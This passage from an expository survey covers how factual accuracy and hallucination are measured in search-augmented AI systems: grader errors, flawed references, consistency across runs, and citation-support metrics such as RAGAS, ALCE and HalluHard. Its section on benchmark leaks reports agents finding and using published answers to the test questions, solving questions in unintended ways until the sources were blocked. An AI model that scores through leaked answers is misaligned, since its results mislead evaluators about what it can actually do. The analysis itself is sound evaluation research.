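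Cheng and colleagues report accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions, the F-score, the share of questions the model declined and the average number of searches. Their results date from December 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The column of wrong answers below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct, of attempted | Searches per question |
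|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 87.6% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 85.5% | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 88.2% | 3.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 89.7% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% | 73.1% | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 71.7% | 3.34 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers because it declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. Searching more did not reliably help. Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.74 searches, the most of any model tested, and got 67.3% right.

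### How often model graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. But in their test with the third annotator, the grader marked 56 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 15 of those were right. These mistakes raised the annotator's measured error rate from 4.1% to 5.6%. Grading mistakes can make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a system is more accurate. For a system with search that scores 95% on SimpleQA, grading mistakes and faulty questions could account for much of the remaining 5%.

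Other tests have found more disagreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers with the reference in view and agreed with two human raters 90.2% and 86.0% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the grader agreed with humans on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer that humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that humans rejected in only 0.9%, so the tested model's accuracy was 62.1% by the grader's judgments and 72.0% by the humans'.

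Other graders are too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well chatbots remember their users, compared two graders, DeepSeek-R1 and the Russian grading model POLLUX, with human labels. Among errors that changed a pass-or-fail verdict, 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too generous, while 64% of POLLUX's were too harsh. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that on TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers and a smaller model, R1-Llama-8B, tended to accept wrong ones.

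Graders have particular trouble with answers that are partly right or less precise than the reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, the answers that graders wrongly failed were typically consistent with the facts but lacked detail. Feng and colleagues ran four model graders twice on the same answers and found that the least stable verdicts were "cannot judge" and intermediate ones such as "partial" or "coarser" (less precise than the reference, such as a year when the question asks for a date). Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out of the score would remove mostly correct answers.

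Hedged answers cause a different problem, because the grader has to decide whether the model answered at all. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on abstention with a person's and found 84% agreement. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader saw an abstention where the person saw an answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, reports that the original instructions led the grader to label wrong responses "not attempted" too readily, which counts hallucinations as abstentions, so its developers tightened the instructions. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search, *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* (2026) counted 29 wrong answers to 50 questions, six of which expressed doubt but still committed to an answer.

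Correct answers that differ from the reference are even harder to grade. On riddles from many cultures, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that model graders rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternative answers, compared with about 5% of the answers that humans had simply labeled correct. The graders shared about two thirds of their errors, so a majority vote would fix only some of the errors. They were also lenient toward strong models, jointly accepting 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected.

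A grader may also ignore the reference when it conflicts with what the grader learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. They had models grade answers that matched either the false reference or the original, with instructions to accept only those that matched the reference provided. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

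Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at following the reference, but their results suggest that reasoning helps. On the same science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3% and the reasoning version to 85.2%. Failure to follow the reference is a particular concern for systems that search, since people use them to ask about recent changes. If a grader's training data predates a change, it may reject an up-to-date reference as false and fail a correct answer.

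Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, to handle answers that are true but missing from the reference list. It normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. It checks any other answer against a short note on the facts, which a model has written from Wikipedia passages without seeing the answer. FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit due to correct answers, compared with 19.8% for the correct-or-incorrect model grader in the table above. However, it gave wrong answers more credit, 7.3% compared with 2.7%, and cost about four times as much to run. FactForm improved on the simpler graders when it used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but with GPT-6.1 Terra its average error was no lower than theirs.

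## What a match with the reference can hide

Even with a perfect grader, a match shows only that the answer agrees with the reference. We can conclude that the system did not hallucinate only if the reference is correct and covers everything in the answer. People also read these scores as evidence that a system searches well, which assumes that the answer came from what the system retrieved, and that what it retrieved was not a copy of the benchmark. A user of the product also needs the result to hold on other days and for other kinds of question.

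### Wrong and outdated references

A wrong reference usually lowers a good system's score, because correct answers are marked wrong. It can also raise the score of a system that repeats the mistake. If a benchmark's developers had taken the Marrow Lane date from the old leaflet, "1961" would be marked correct and "1962" wrong.

Wei and colleagues' estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty may be too low. They looked for faults only where a third annotator's answer differed from the reference. If all three annotators relied on websites that repeated the same mistake, the question would have appeared sound.

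Haas and colleagues compared the sources themselves when they built SimpleQA Verified. Of 1,218 questions, they dropped 145 (12%) because sources conflicted, 101 with non-numeric answers and 44 with numeric ones. This clean-up raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%. A reference can be right even when some source contradicts it, so the 12% is not an error rate. But on questions like these, a system that searches carefully may find good support for an answer that the grader rejects.

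More thorough research seems to have lowered ChatGPT agent's score on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent gets 91.4% of questions right and 7.9% wrong, while the older o3 with browsing gets 95.4% right and 4.6% wrong. When OpenAI looked into the difference, it found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, such as reliance on Wikipedia pages that may be inaccurate. Most SimpleQA questions have Wikipedia as a source, so a system that stops there will tend to match the reference, while one that finds a better source may not.

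Flawed references probably explain only part of the gap. The agent gave about 140 more wrong answers than o3, and a 3% fault rate would affect about 130 questions. Faults could explain the whole gap only if the agent departed from the reference on practically every faulty question while o3 matched it, or if SimpleQA has more faults than Wei and colleagues estimated. The agent also did worse than o3 on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, with 4.3% wrong compared with 2.4%. OpenAI said it was considering updates to SimpleQA but did not say how many references it thought were wrong.

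References can also become outdated. Benchmark developers mostly avoid this by leaving out facts that change, as SimpleQA does. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, excludes running box-office totals, live sports standings and chart positions. This keeps the references from going out of date, but it also removes many of the questions for which people most need search. Developers could instead keep updating the references, but that takes work for as long as anyone uses the benchmark.

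### Claims the reference does not cover

If the reference answer to a question about a bridge is "1962", a grader will pass "1962, designed by Anna Berg" even if someone else designed the bridge. This makes a system look more truthful than it is, because the grader penalizes a false addition only when it contradicts the reference.

An answer that matches the reference can contain unsupported details even when the model has been given the evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of documents with each question and told them to answer from those documents. GPT-4.1 graded each answer only against the reference, without seeing the documents, so a model could add a detail that was in none of the documents and still pass.

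Comparing only the final answer with the reference leaves more unchecked when a question takes several steps. One FACTS question is about how many solo albums the most-followed Instagram user of 2017 released. The reference answer is two, so a system that picked the wrong singer would still pass if that singer had also released two.

Real answers contain a lot of text that a match with the reference doesn't check. With browsing on, o3 was wrong on 4.6% of SimpleQA's single-fact questions, but OpenAI found a major error in 22.0% of its responses to typical ChatGPT prompts. Those responses averaged nearly nine claims each. The extra claims give a model many more chances to be wrong, but they are not the only reason for the gap, because the prompts and the grading also differ.

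An evaluator can avoid unchecked claims by asking for short answers. If the entire response is "1962", the reference covers all of it. But the score then describes a system that gives one-word answers, and most products write paragraphs. For those, the evaluator has to extract the claims the reference doesn't cover and check them against something else.

### Answers from memory or luck

Someone who only wants to know when the footbridge opened may not care whether the system found the year in the retrieved evidence or recalled it from training. But the difference matters to anyone who uses the score to measure search, because a system can also match the reference from memory or, especially on multiple-choice questions, by guessing.

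The simplest control is to run the same questions without search. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* reported that o3 hallucinated on 51% of SimpleQA. OpenAI later explained that its earlier o3 figures came from tests without browsing. At most 49% of the answers were therefore correct without search, compared with 95.4% with it, so search added at least 46 percentage points.

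On other benchmarks, search adds very little. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent from Alibaba, on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. It scored 91.3% with search and 89.0% without, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Models can answer some questions from memory even when the questions were designed to require long searches. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions, each of which combines several obscure clues. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5% of them without any tools. This figure counts a question as answered if any of four attempts succeeded, so it overstates how often a single attempt succeeds. If every question were equally hard, a 14% chance of success on each attempt would produce it.

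The same researchers then tested what happens when a search cannot find the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents, and removed every document that supported the correct answer. Six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of questions without search but only 6.2% with this depleted library, again counting the best of four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this drop as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses and abandon even good ones they cannot confirm. The agents' queries support this view, since in more than half of them the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document.

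The drop could also reflect good behavior, since a system that refuses to state what its sources don't support should score lower when the supporting documents are gone. The scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, and some of the remaining documents were close enough to the topic to mislead the agents. The experiment is better evidence that memory contributes to BrowseComp scores than that the agents behaved badly.

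One remedy is to ask about facts too recent for the model to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before its construction. It excludes widely reported events because developers may add them to a model soon after they happen. No model got more than 2% right without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People who tried both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem harder in general. This remedy stops working once developers train models on pages from those 90 days, and someone then has to write new questions.

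### Questions about invented entities

Itai and colleagues wrote LIT-RAGBench about fictional companies, products and people so that a model couldn't have memorized the facts unless it was trained on the benchmark itself. In one question, the model has to name the research theme that a company called GreenWave had officially adopted in 2024. According to one document, GreenWave's joint project with Seikai University won a certain grant. Another document contains a table of the grant's recipients, which gives the theme as a biopolymer that breaks down microplastics. A model is very unlikely to produce that answer without reading both documents.

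The benchmark has 114 questions in Japanese, plus an English translation. For 54 of them, the model receives at least eight passages in random order, some containing the evidence and others that only share keywords with the question. Another 54 are the same questions without the useful passages, so the model should decline to answer. In the last six, the evidence is contradictory or cut off.

This pairing separates two abilities that a single accuracy score would combine. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining, with 96.7% on the English version, but it also declined 37% of the answerable English questions. GPT-5 declined only 9% of those and had the highest overall score, 87.2%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better at both.

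Itai and colleagues wanted to test the model's reading separately from its searching, which makes the test less realistic. The model never has to write a search query or judge which websites are reliable. Because the entities are invented, the retrieved text also doesn't conflict with the model's training data. In real systems, the two can conflict when a fact has changed since training, and a model that answers correctly about the invented company GreenWave might still give an outdated answer from its training data about a real one. The test set is also small. Only twelve questions require combining documents, so each is worth about eight percentage points of the score on those questions.

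### When the search finds the benchmark

A search can return the benchmark's own questions and answers, because developers publish them and other websites copy them. OpenAI warns in its report on ChatGPT agent that this can artificially raise scores on tests of reasoning. Checking whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer would not catch this, because the leaked page states the answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how often searches turn up test material from six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three events: a search result that points to a site likely to host test material, a page that contains the question but not the answer, and a page that contains both. A model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether a page gave the answer away. When people checked its decisions on MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it had reported were real. On a smaller benchmark, Medbullets, it found 83% of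 the leaks that people had identified, so leaks may be somewhat more common than it reported.

The table gives results for Tongyi Deep Research. The shares of leaked answers are calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
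| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, which study sites and forums reproduce widely. When the agent found a leaked answer on one of these sites, it was right about 95% of the time. On questions where it only saw links to suspicious sites, it was right 84% of the time. If it would also have scored 84% on the leaked questions without the leaks, then the leaks added about 2.5 points to its total score, and most of the 15-point gain from search came from something else.

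Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole subset and 20.8% on the questions for which no suspicious site appeared in its search results. But it found leaked answers to only three questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions for which no such site appeared than it did overall.

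Leaks can be frequent without raising the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 right with search and 97 without, so the leaks can't have added much. They would still make it impossible to tell from the search record whether the agent had done any medical research.

Anthropic's BrowseComp scores fell slightly when it blocked the leaks. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that a better detection method flagged 11 questions that its multi-agent system had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions. The system still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions. The system got five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These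 corrections cover only the cases that Anthropic's earlier method had missed, so they understate how much leaks would raise the scores with no blocking at all.

Blocking known sites works only until someone copies the answers to a new one. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, or keeping test questions private. But a closed collection can also contain the answers. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. It is debatable whether that is cheating, since a good researcher would also look for the original article.

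### Whether the result repeats

Most benchmark scores come from asking each question once or a few times, but the model's output varies between runs, and in a system with search the retrieved pages can vary too. The chance of at least one error grows with each repeat, as it does with each claim in an answer. A system with an independent 95% chance of being right each time has only a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row.

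Over a thousand questions, lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out, so the average score can be stable even while individual answers change. This doesn't bias the average, but the average overstates the share of questions that the system answers correctly every time. Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on every attempt for 92.4% of groups of easy questions. When one success was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. The questions cover tasks such as simple arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the test doesn't measure variation that comes from searching.

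Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is studying the same problem in chatbots' answers to factual and civic questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone phrases the question differently. For its first report in 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated repeated responses to 22 questions, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

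Many of the answers were reliable, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. Because it asked so few questions, its report is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are. Still, a benchmark run on a single day could miss them, or could fall on the one day a system did badly.

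Evaluators could show the difference by repeating each question and publishing both the average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly every time. If the repeats are weeks apart, evaluators also need to know what was true on each date, because a changed answer may be a correct update.

### Whether the questions resemble real use

Short questions with one settled answer are easy to grade, but many important questions don't have one. The Open Data Institute studies "citizen queries", in which people ask how government rules on matters such as benefits, taxes and immigration apply to them. The right answer depends on the person's circumstances. Full Fact found that several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer could match a reference written for England and still mislead someone in Scotland.

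An answer to a news question can also get the main fact right but misrepresent the story. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresented news, regardless of language or country.

It is hard to say in general whether unrepresentative questions make scores too high or too low. SimpleQA is harder than ordinary trivia because each question had already led a model to answer incorrectly. But for a system with search, a question whose single answer is on a public web page is easier than one about someone's entitlement to benefits.

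Evaluators can replace the single reference with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a report on an earlier search agent, describes using rubrics to grade open-ended tasks in training. A rubric can require an answer to mention that the rules differ in Scotland, but it doesn't cover false claims its writers didn't anticipate. Fact-checkers who read the whole answer can catch those, but this takes far more work per question. Full Fact's first report covered 22 questions, while SimpleQA has 4,326.

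## Judging whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer

A support check also covers claims the reference answer leaves out, but the evaluator has to decide how to divide the answer into claims, which text to check them against, and what counts as support. Each choice can change the score.

### What support means

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined support under the name Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A claim s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement

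"According to P, s"

where the reader interprets s as of a particular time. The system must also have provided P along with the claim, so a true sentence with no source fails.

A judge needs to know when the system wrote an answer, because the truth of some claims depends on the date. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true now but was false in 2010. Answers based on search often contain words like "currently" or "last month", and the judge may read them weeks later.

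A passage can support a claim that the reader has to infer from it. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. According to the source passage, Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and the album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The passage doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out from these dates, so the claim is supported. If the passage gave only the years, a reader couldn't tell whether he was 24 or 25, and the claim would not be supported.

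Other cases are harder to settle. In one that Rashkin and colleagues list as difficult, a passage gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system claims that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions, which the passage specifies only for the first. Two evaluators could apply Rashkin and colleagues' definition properly and still disagree, because they expect different background knowledge of the reader or require different levels of confidence.

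The definition deliberately leaves out the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

To apply the definition, an evaluator first splits the answer into claims. "1962, designed by Anna Berg" contains two. The evaluator then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, because the judge may see it without the surrounding conversation. The first becomes "The Marrow Lane footbridge opened in 1962". In the Harrison example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". Replacing "he" with the name would not be enough, since Harrison was 25 for only one year.

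The evaluator next chooses the evidence set and asks a judge whether the evidence entails each claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Passage A, which gives 1962 as the opening year and names no designer, entails the claim that the bridge opened in 1962, contradicts the claim that it opened in 1964, and does not address the claim that Berg designed it. Researchers call this task natural language inference, and some judges are small models trained for it.

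Under the AIS definition, evidence supports an answer only if it entails the answer, but some software uses a looser standard. The evaluation tool DeepEval penalizes only contradictions, and in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) it gave a faithfulness score of 0.978 to a system that had received no passages.

Finally, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a rate per answer or per claim. The rate per claim has two versions. Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes nine, of which three are supported. Pooling the claims gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores gives 67%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

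### RAGAS

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, automated the procedure with two prompts to a language model, at the time GPT-3.5. The first prompt contains the question and the answer, and asks for one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second contains the retrieved passages and the statements. It asks whether the passages support each statement, with a brief explanation before each yes or no. The faithfulness score is

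F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge finds supported. A contradicted statement and one that the passages don't address both count as "no". F is undefined for an answer that makes no claims, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for refusals. The method is still in use, for example in *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R.

Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Human annotators then chose the answer that was more faithful to the page, and the RAGAS score was higher for the same answer in 95% of cases. When Es and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the annotators' choices 72% of the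 time. When they asked it to pick the better answer directly, its picks matched 54% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance.

Splitting the answer into statements therefore seems to help a lot, at least with a model as weak as GPT-3.5. But the comparison was easy because the events took place after the model's training data ended, so an answer from memory would usually contain far more unsupported material than one written with access to the page. Most users of the score need it to detect a single unsupported claim in an otherwise good answer, which is harder.

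### ALCE and citations

RAGAS ignores citations. ALCE, a benchmark that *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced, compares each sentence with the passages cited for it. It has two measures, which *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) summarizes as the percentage of sentences that their cited passages entail and the percentage of citations that help support their sentences:

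citation recall = supported sentences / all sentences

citation precision = useful citations / all citations

For recall, the judge checks whether a sentence's cited passages, read together, support it, and a sentence with no citation fails. For precision, a citation is useful if its sentence passes the recall test and either the citation alone supports the whole sentence or the other citations don't support it without that one.

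Suppose a search about the Marrow Lane footbridge returns four pages:

| Page | What it says about the bridge |
|---|---|
| A | It opened in 1962 |
| C | It is made of steel and is 40 meters long |
| D | It is made of steel |
| E | Anna Berg designed it |

The system answers, with its citations in parentheses: "The footbridge opened in 1962 (A). It is made of steel and is 40 meters long (C, D). Anna Berg designed it (A)."

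Page A supports the first sentence, and pages C and D together support the second. The third sentence is unsupported because it cites only page A, which doesn't name a designer. Citation recall is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. The first citation to A and the citation to C are useful because each page supports its whole sentence alone. The citation to D isn't useful because D doesn't give the length and C is sufficient without it. The second citation to A isn't useful because the third sentence is unsupported. Two of the four citations are therefore useful, so citation precision is 2/4, or 0.50. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports citation F1, which combines recall and precision with the formula used earlier for token overlap. Here it is 0.57.

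The verdict on page D seems harsh, since D does say that the bridge is steel, and a reader might welcome a second source. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real case like this one and proposes judging the separate claims within each sentence instead. ALCE's judge, an 11-billion-parameter natural language inference model, cannot detect partial support. Human annotators disagreed with about a third of its decisions to mark a citation irrelevant.

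ALCE judges each sentence as a whole, which also affects recall. If no page gave the length of the bridge, the second sentence would get no credit, whereas RAGAS would credit the claim about the steel.

### Which text counts as evidence

The same answer makes four claims, and its faithfulness score depends on which evidence they are checked against. Suppose the product shows a quoted fragment from each cited page, and the fragment from page C ends before the length is given.

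| Claim | All retrieved pages | Cited pages | Quoted fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1962 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Made of steel | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 40 meters long | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Designed by Anna Berg | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| **Faithfulness score** | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

A developer who wants to know whether the model adds information that wasn't retrieved should check the answer against all the retrieved pages. By that standard, this answer is perfect. But a reader who follows the links won't find Anna Berg, because the answer doesn't cite the only page that names her, so 0.75 describes the answer better for that reader. The fragments matter to someone who checks the answer without opening any pages.

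Adding text to the evidence set cannot lower an answer's score if the judge makes no mistakes and the new text does not conflict with the old. A conflict makes the verdict unclear. If the search had also returned the leaflet that gives 1961, a reader could still agree that the bridge opened in 1962 "according to page A", but not according to all the pages together. Under the RAGAS prompt, the judge must determine whether the information in the passages supports a statement, but there is no rule for passages that disagree, so the judge has to decide how to treat them.

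An evaluator who uses only the cited pages can either pool them or check each sentence against the pages cited for it. If the answer had cited page E for the opening year, the pooled pages would contain Berg's name and the claim about her would pass. ALCE would still fail the claim, because page E is cited for a different sentence.

### Supplied documents and FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from the same Google suite as the search questions described earlier, avoids the choice by supplying the evidence. The model receives a document and a request, with instructions to answer only from the document. The judges then compare the response with that document. This makes the test repeatable but, as in LIT-RAGBench, leaves out the search step.

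Several judge models score each response, and the benchmark averages their scores. A single judge could distort the ranking by scoring responses from its own developer's models too highly.

The judges separately check whether the response addresses the request, and a response that doesn't address it will fail even if the document fully supports what it says. Without this check, a model could get a perfect score by copying an irrelevant sentence from the document.

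RAGAS deals with the same problem through a second score, answer relevance. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the score is the average similarity between those questions and the original question. Answer relevance agreed with human judgments in 78% of comparisons, less often than the faithfulness score did. Because RAGAS reports the two scores separately, a developer can hide well-supported but useless answers by quoting only the faithfulness score.

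Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the FACTS suite and that a Google model topped its leaderboard. But the suite keeps some test questions private, which makes it harder for any developer, including Google, to tune a model to them.

### Agents that read many pages

An agent's evidence set grows with each step. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, write the agent's history after step t as

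Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(tool, parameters, result)}

where each tool call either searches for pages or fetches the content of one. To check a claim against everything retrieved, a judge may have to find one relevant sentence among the results of many steps. Even a few passages can cause trouble. *ALiiCE* notes that the passages cited for one sentence, when joined together, can be too long for ALCE's judge, which may then miss the part that supports the claim.

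The answers are longer too, so checking them sentence by sentence works poorly. Some sentences in a report express common knowledge and need no citation, while a single factual statement may span several sentences with one citation at the end. A method that fails every uncited sentence would penalize both. Xu and colleagues instead divide the report at its citations, so that each block contains all the text since the previous citation.

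They also avoid asking a judge whether each cited page supports its block. Their agents search a fixed collection of about 11 million web pages, and the 84 test questions, which come from Bing's search logs, have labels that identify relevant passages. Before testing, a model extracts short pieces of information called nuggets from those passages, records which page each came from, and merges near-duplicates. During scoring, a judge decides which nuggets each block supports. The pages those nuggets came from are the ones the block should have cited:

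citation recall = correctly cited pages / pages the block should cite

citation precision = correctly cited pages / all pages the block cites

These measures have the same names as ALCE's but can give very different results. If three pages state that the footbridge opened in 1962 and a block cites one of them, the block's recall is 1/3. ALCE would give it a recall of 1, and most readers would be satisfied with one good source. Citing a page that supports the block but has no relevance label also lowers precision. In effect, Xu and colleagues compare the citations with a reference list of pages, so an incomplete list causes the same kind of error as an incomplete list of reference answers.

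In return, the method is cheaper because one round of judging measures both the citations and how much of the important information the report covers. It is also easier to repeat because the pages cannot change between runs. Xu and colleagues tested a range of models and found that the models tended to write the final report from internal knowledge, even after searching. Xu and colleagues consider this undesirable because a reader cannot trace such statements to a source.

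### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, checks citations to sources on the open web. Its *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the first two responses, another model uses the conversation to write a natural follow-up question. Outside coding, the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims.

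The developers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-coding fields. They extracted the claims and their citations from every response, then sampled five claims per response, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. Sampling a fixed number keeps long responses from having too much weight in the result, but a model that makes only cautious claims can still score well.

For each claim, a judge searches the web for the cited source and downloads the full text, including PDFs. It first checks whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation, then whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In the site's example, a response cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the paper requires answers that don't change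 over time, so the claim fails.

The judge's instructions are stricter than Rashkin and colleagues' definition. The source must fully support every part of a claim, and the judge may not infer details that the source doesn't state. A judge who took this literally might reject the claim that Harrison was 25. In the legal questions, a claim fails if its citation has the wrong year, even if the case otherwise supports it. The one lenient rule is that a claim doesn't count as a hallucination if a technical problem prevents the judge from opening its source.

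HalluHard uses the full text of the cited source as evidence, whether or not the model opened it. This allows it to test models that lack search and have to cite sources from memory, but a pass does not show that the model used the source. The developers left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links that Google's search tool returned.

For coding, GPT-5-mini with web search reads the whole response and looks for errors in package installation, imports and function calls. It needs the whole response because a function may be defined earlier in the same code, and a judge that only searched the web for it would find nothing and wrongly report a hallucination. A single error makes the entire response count as a hallucination, so the coding rate is a share of 600 responses, while the other rates are shares of claims.

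The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the developers tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 is the reasoning version.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
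| GPT-5.2, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from about 60% to about 30%. That average combines rates per claim with rates per response. Without coding, which is scored differently from the other three fields, the rate fell further, from 71.5% to 30.6%. Search helped most in research and medicine. In coding, it helped GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it. GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse with search in law, but that difference may mean little, since its legal hallucination rate without search varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on how much reasoning it did.

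For the research questions, the developers also reported how often a claim cited a source that didn't exist or didn't match the citation. For Opus 4.5, this rate was 38.6% without search and 7.0% with it. Subtracting these rates from the totals in the table gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, which fell from 45.4% without search to 22.6% with it.

GPT-5.2's bad references became similarly rare, falling from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%. But the share of its claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Search helped it find real papers much more than it helped it describe them correctly. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. The judge could open them, so it often checked claims against text the model had never seen.

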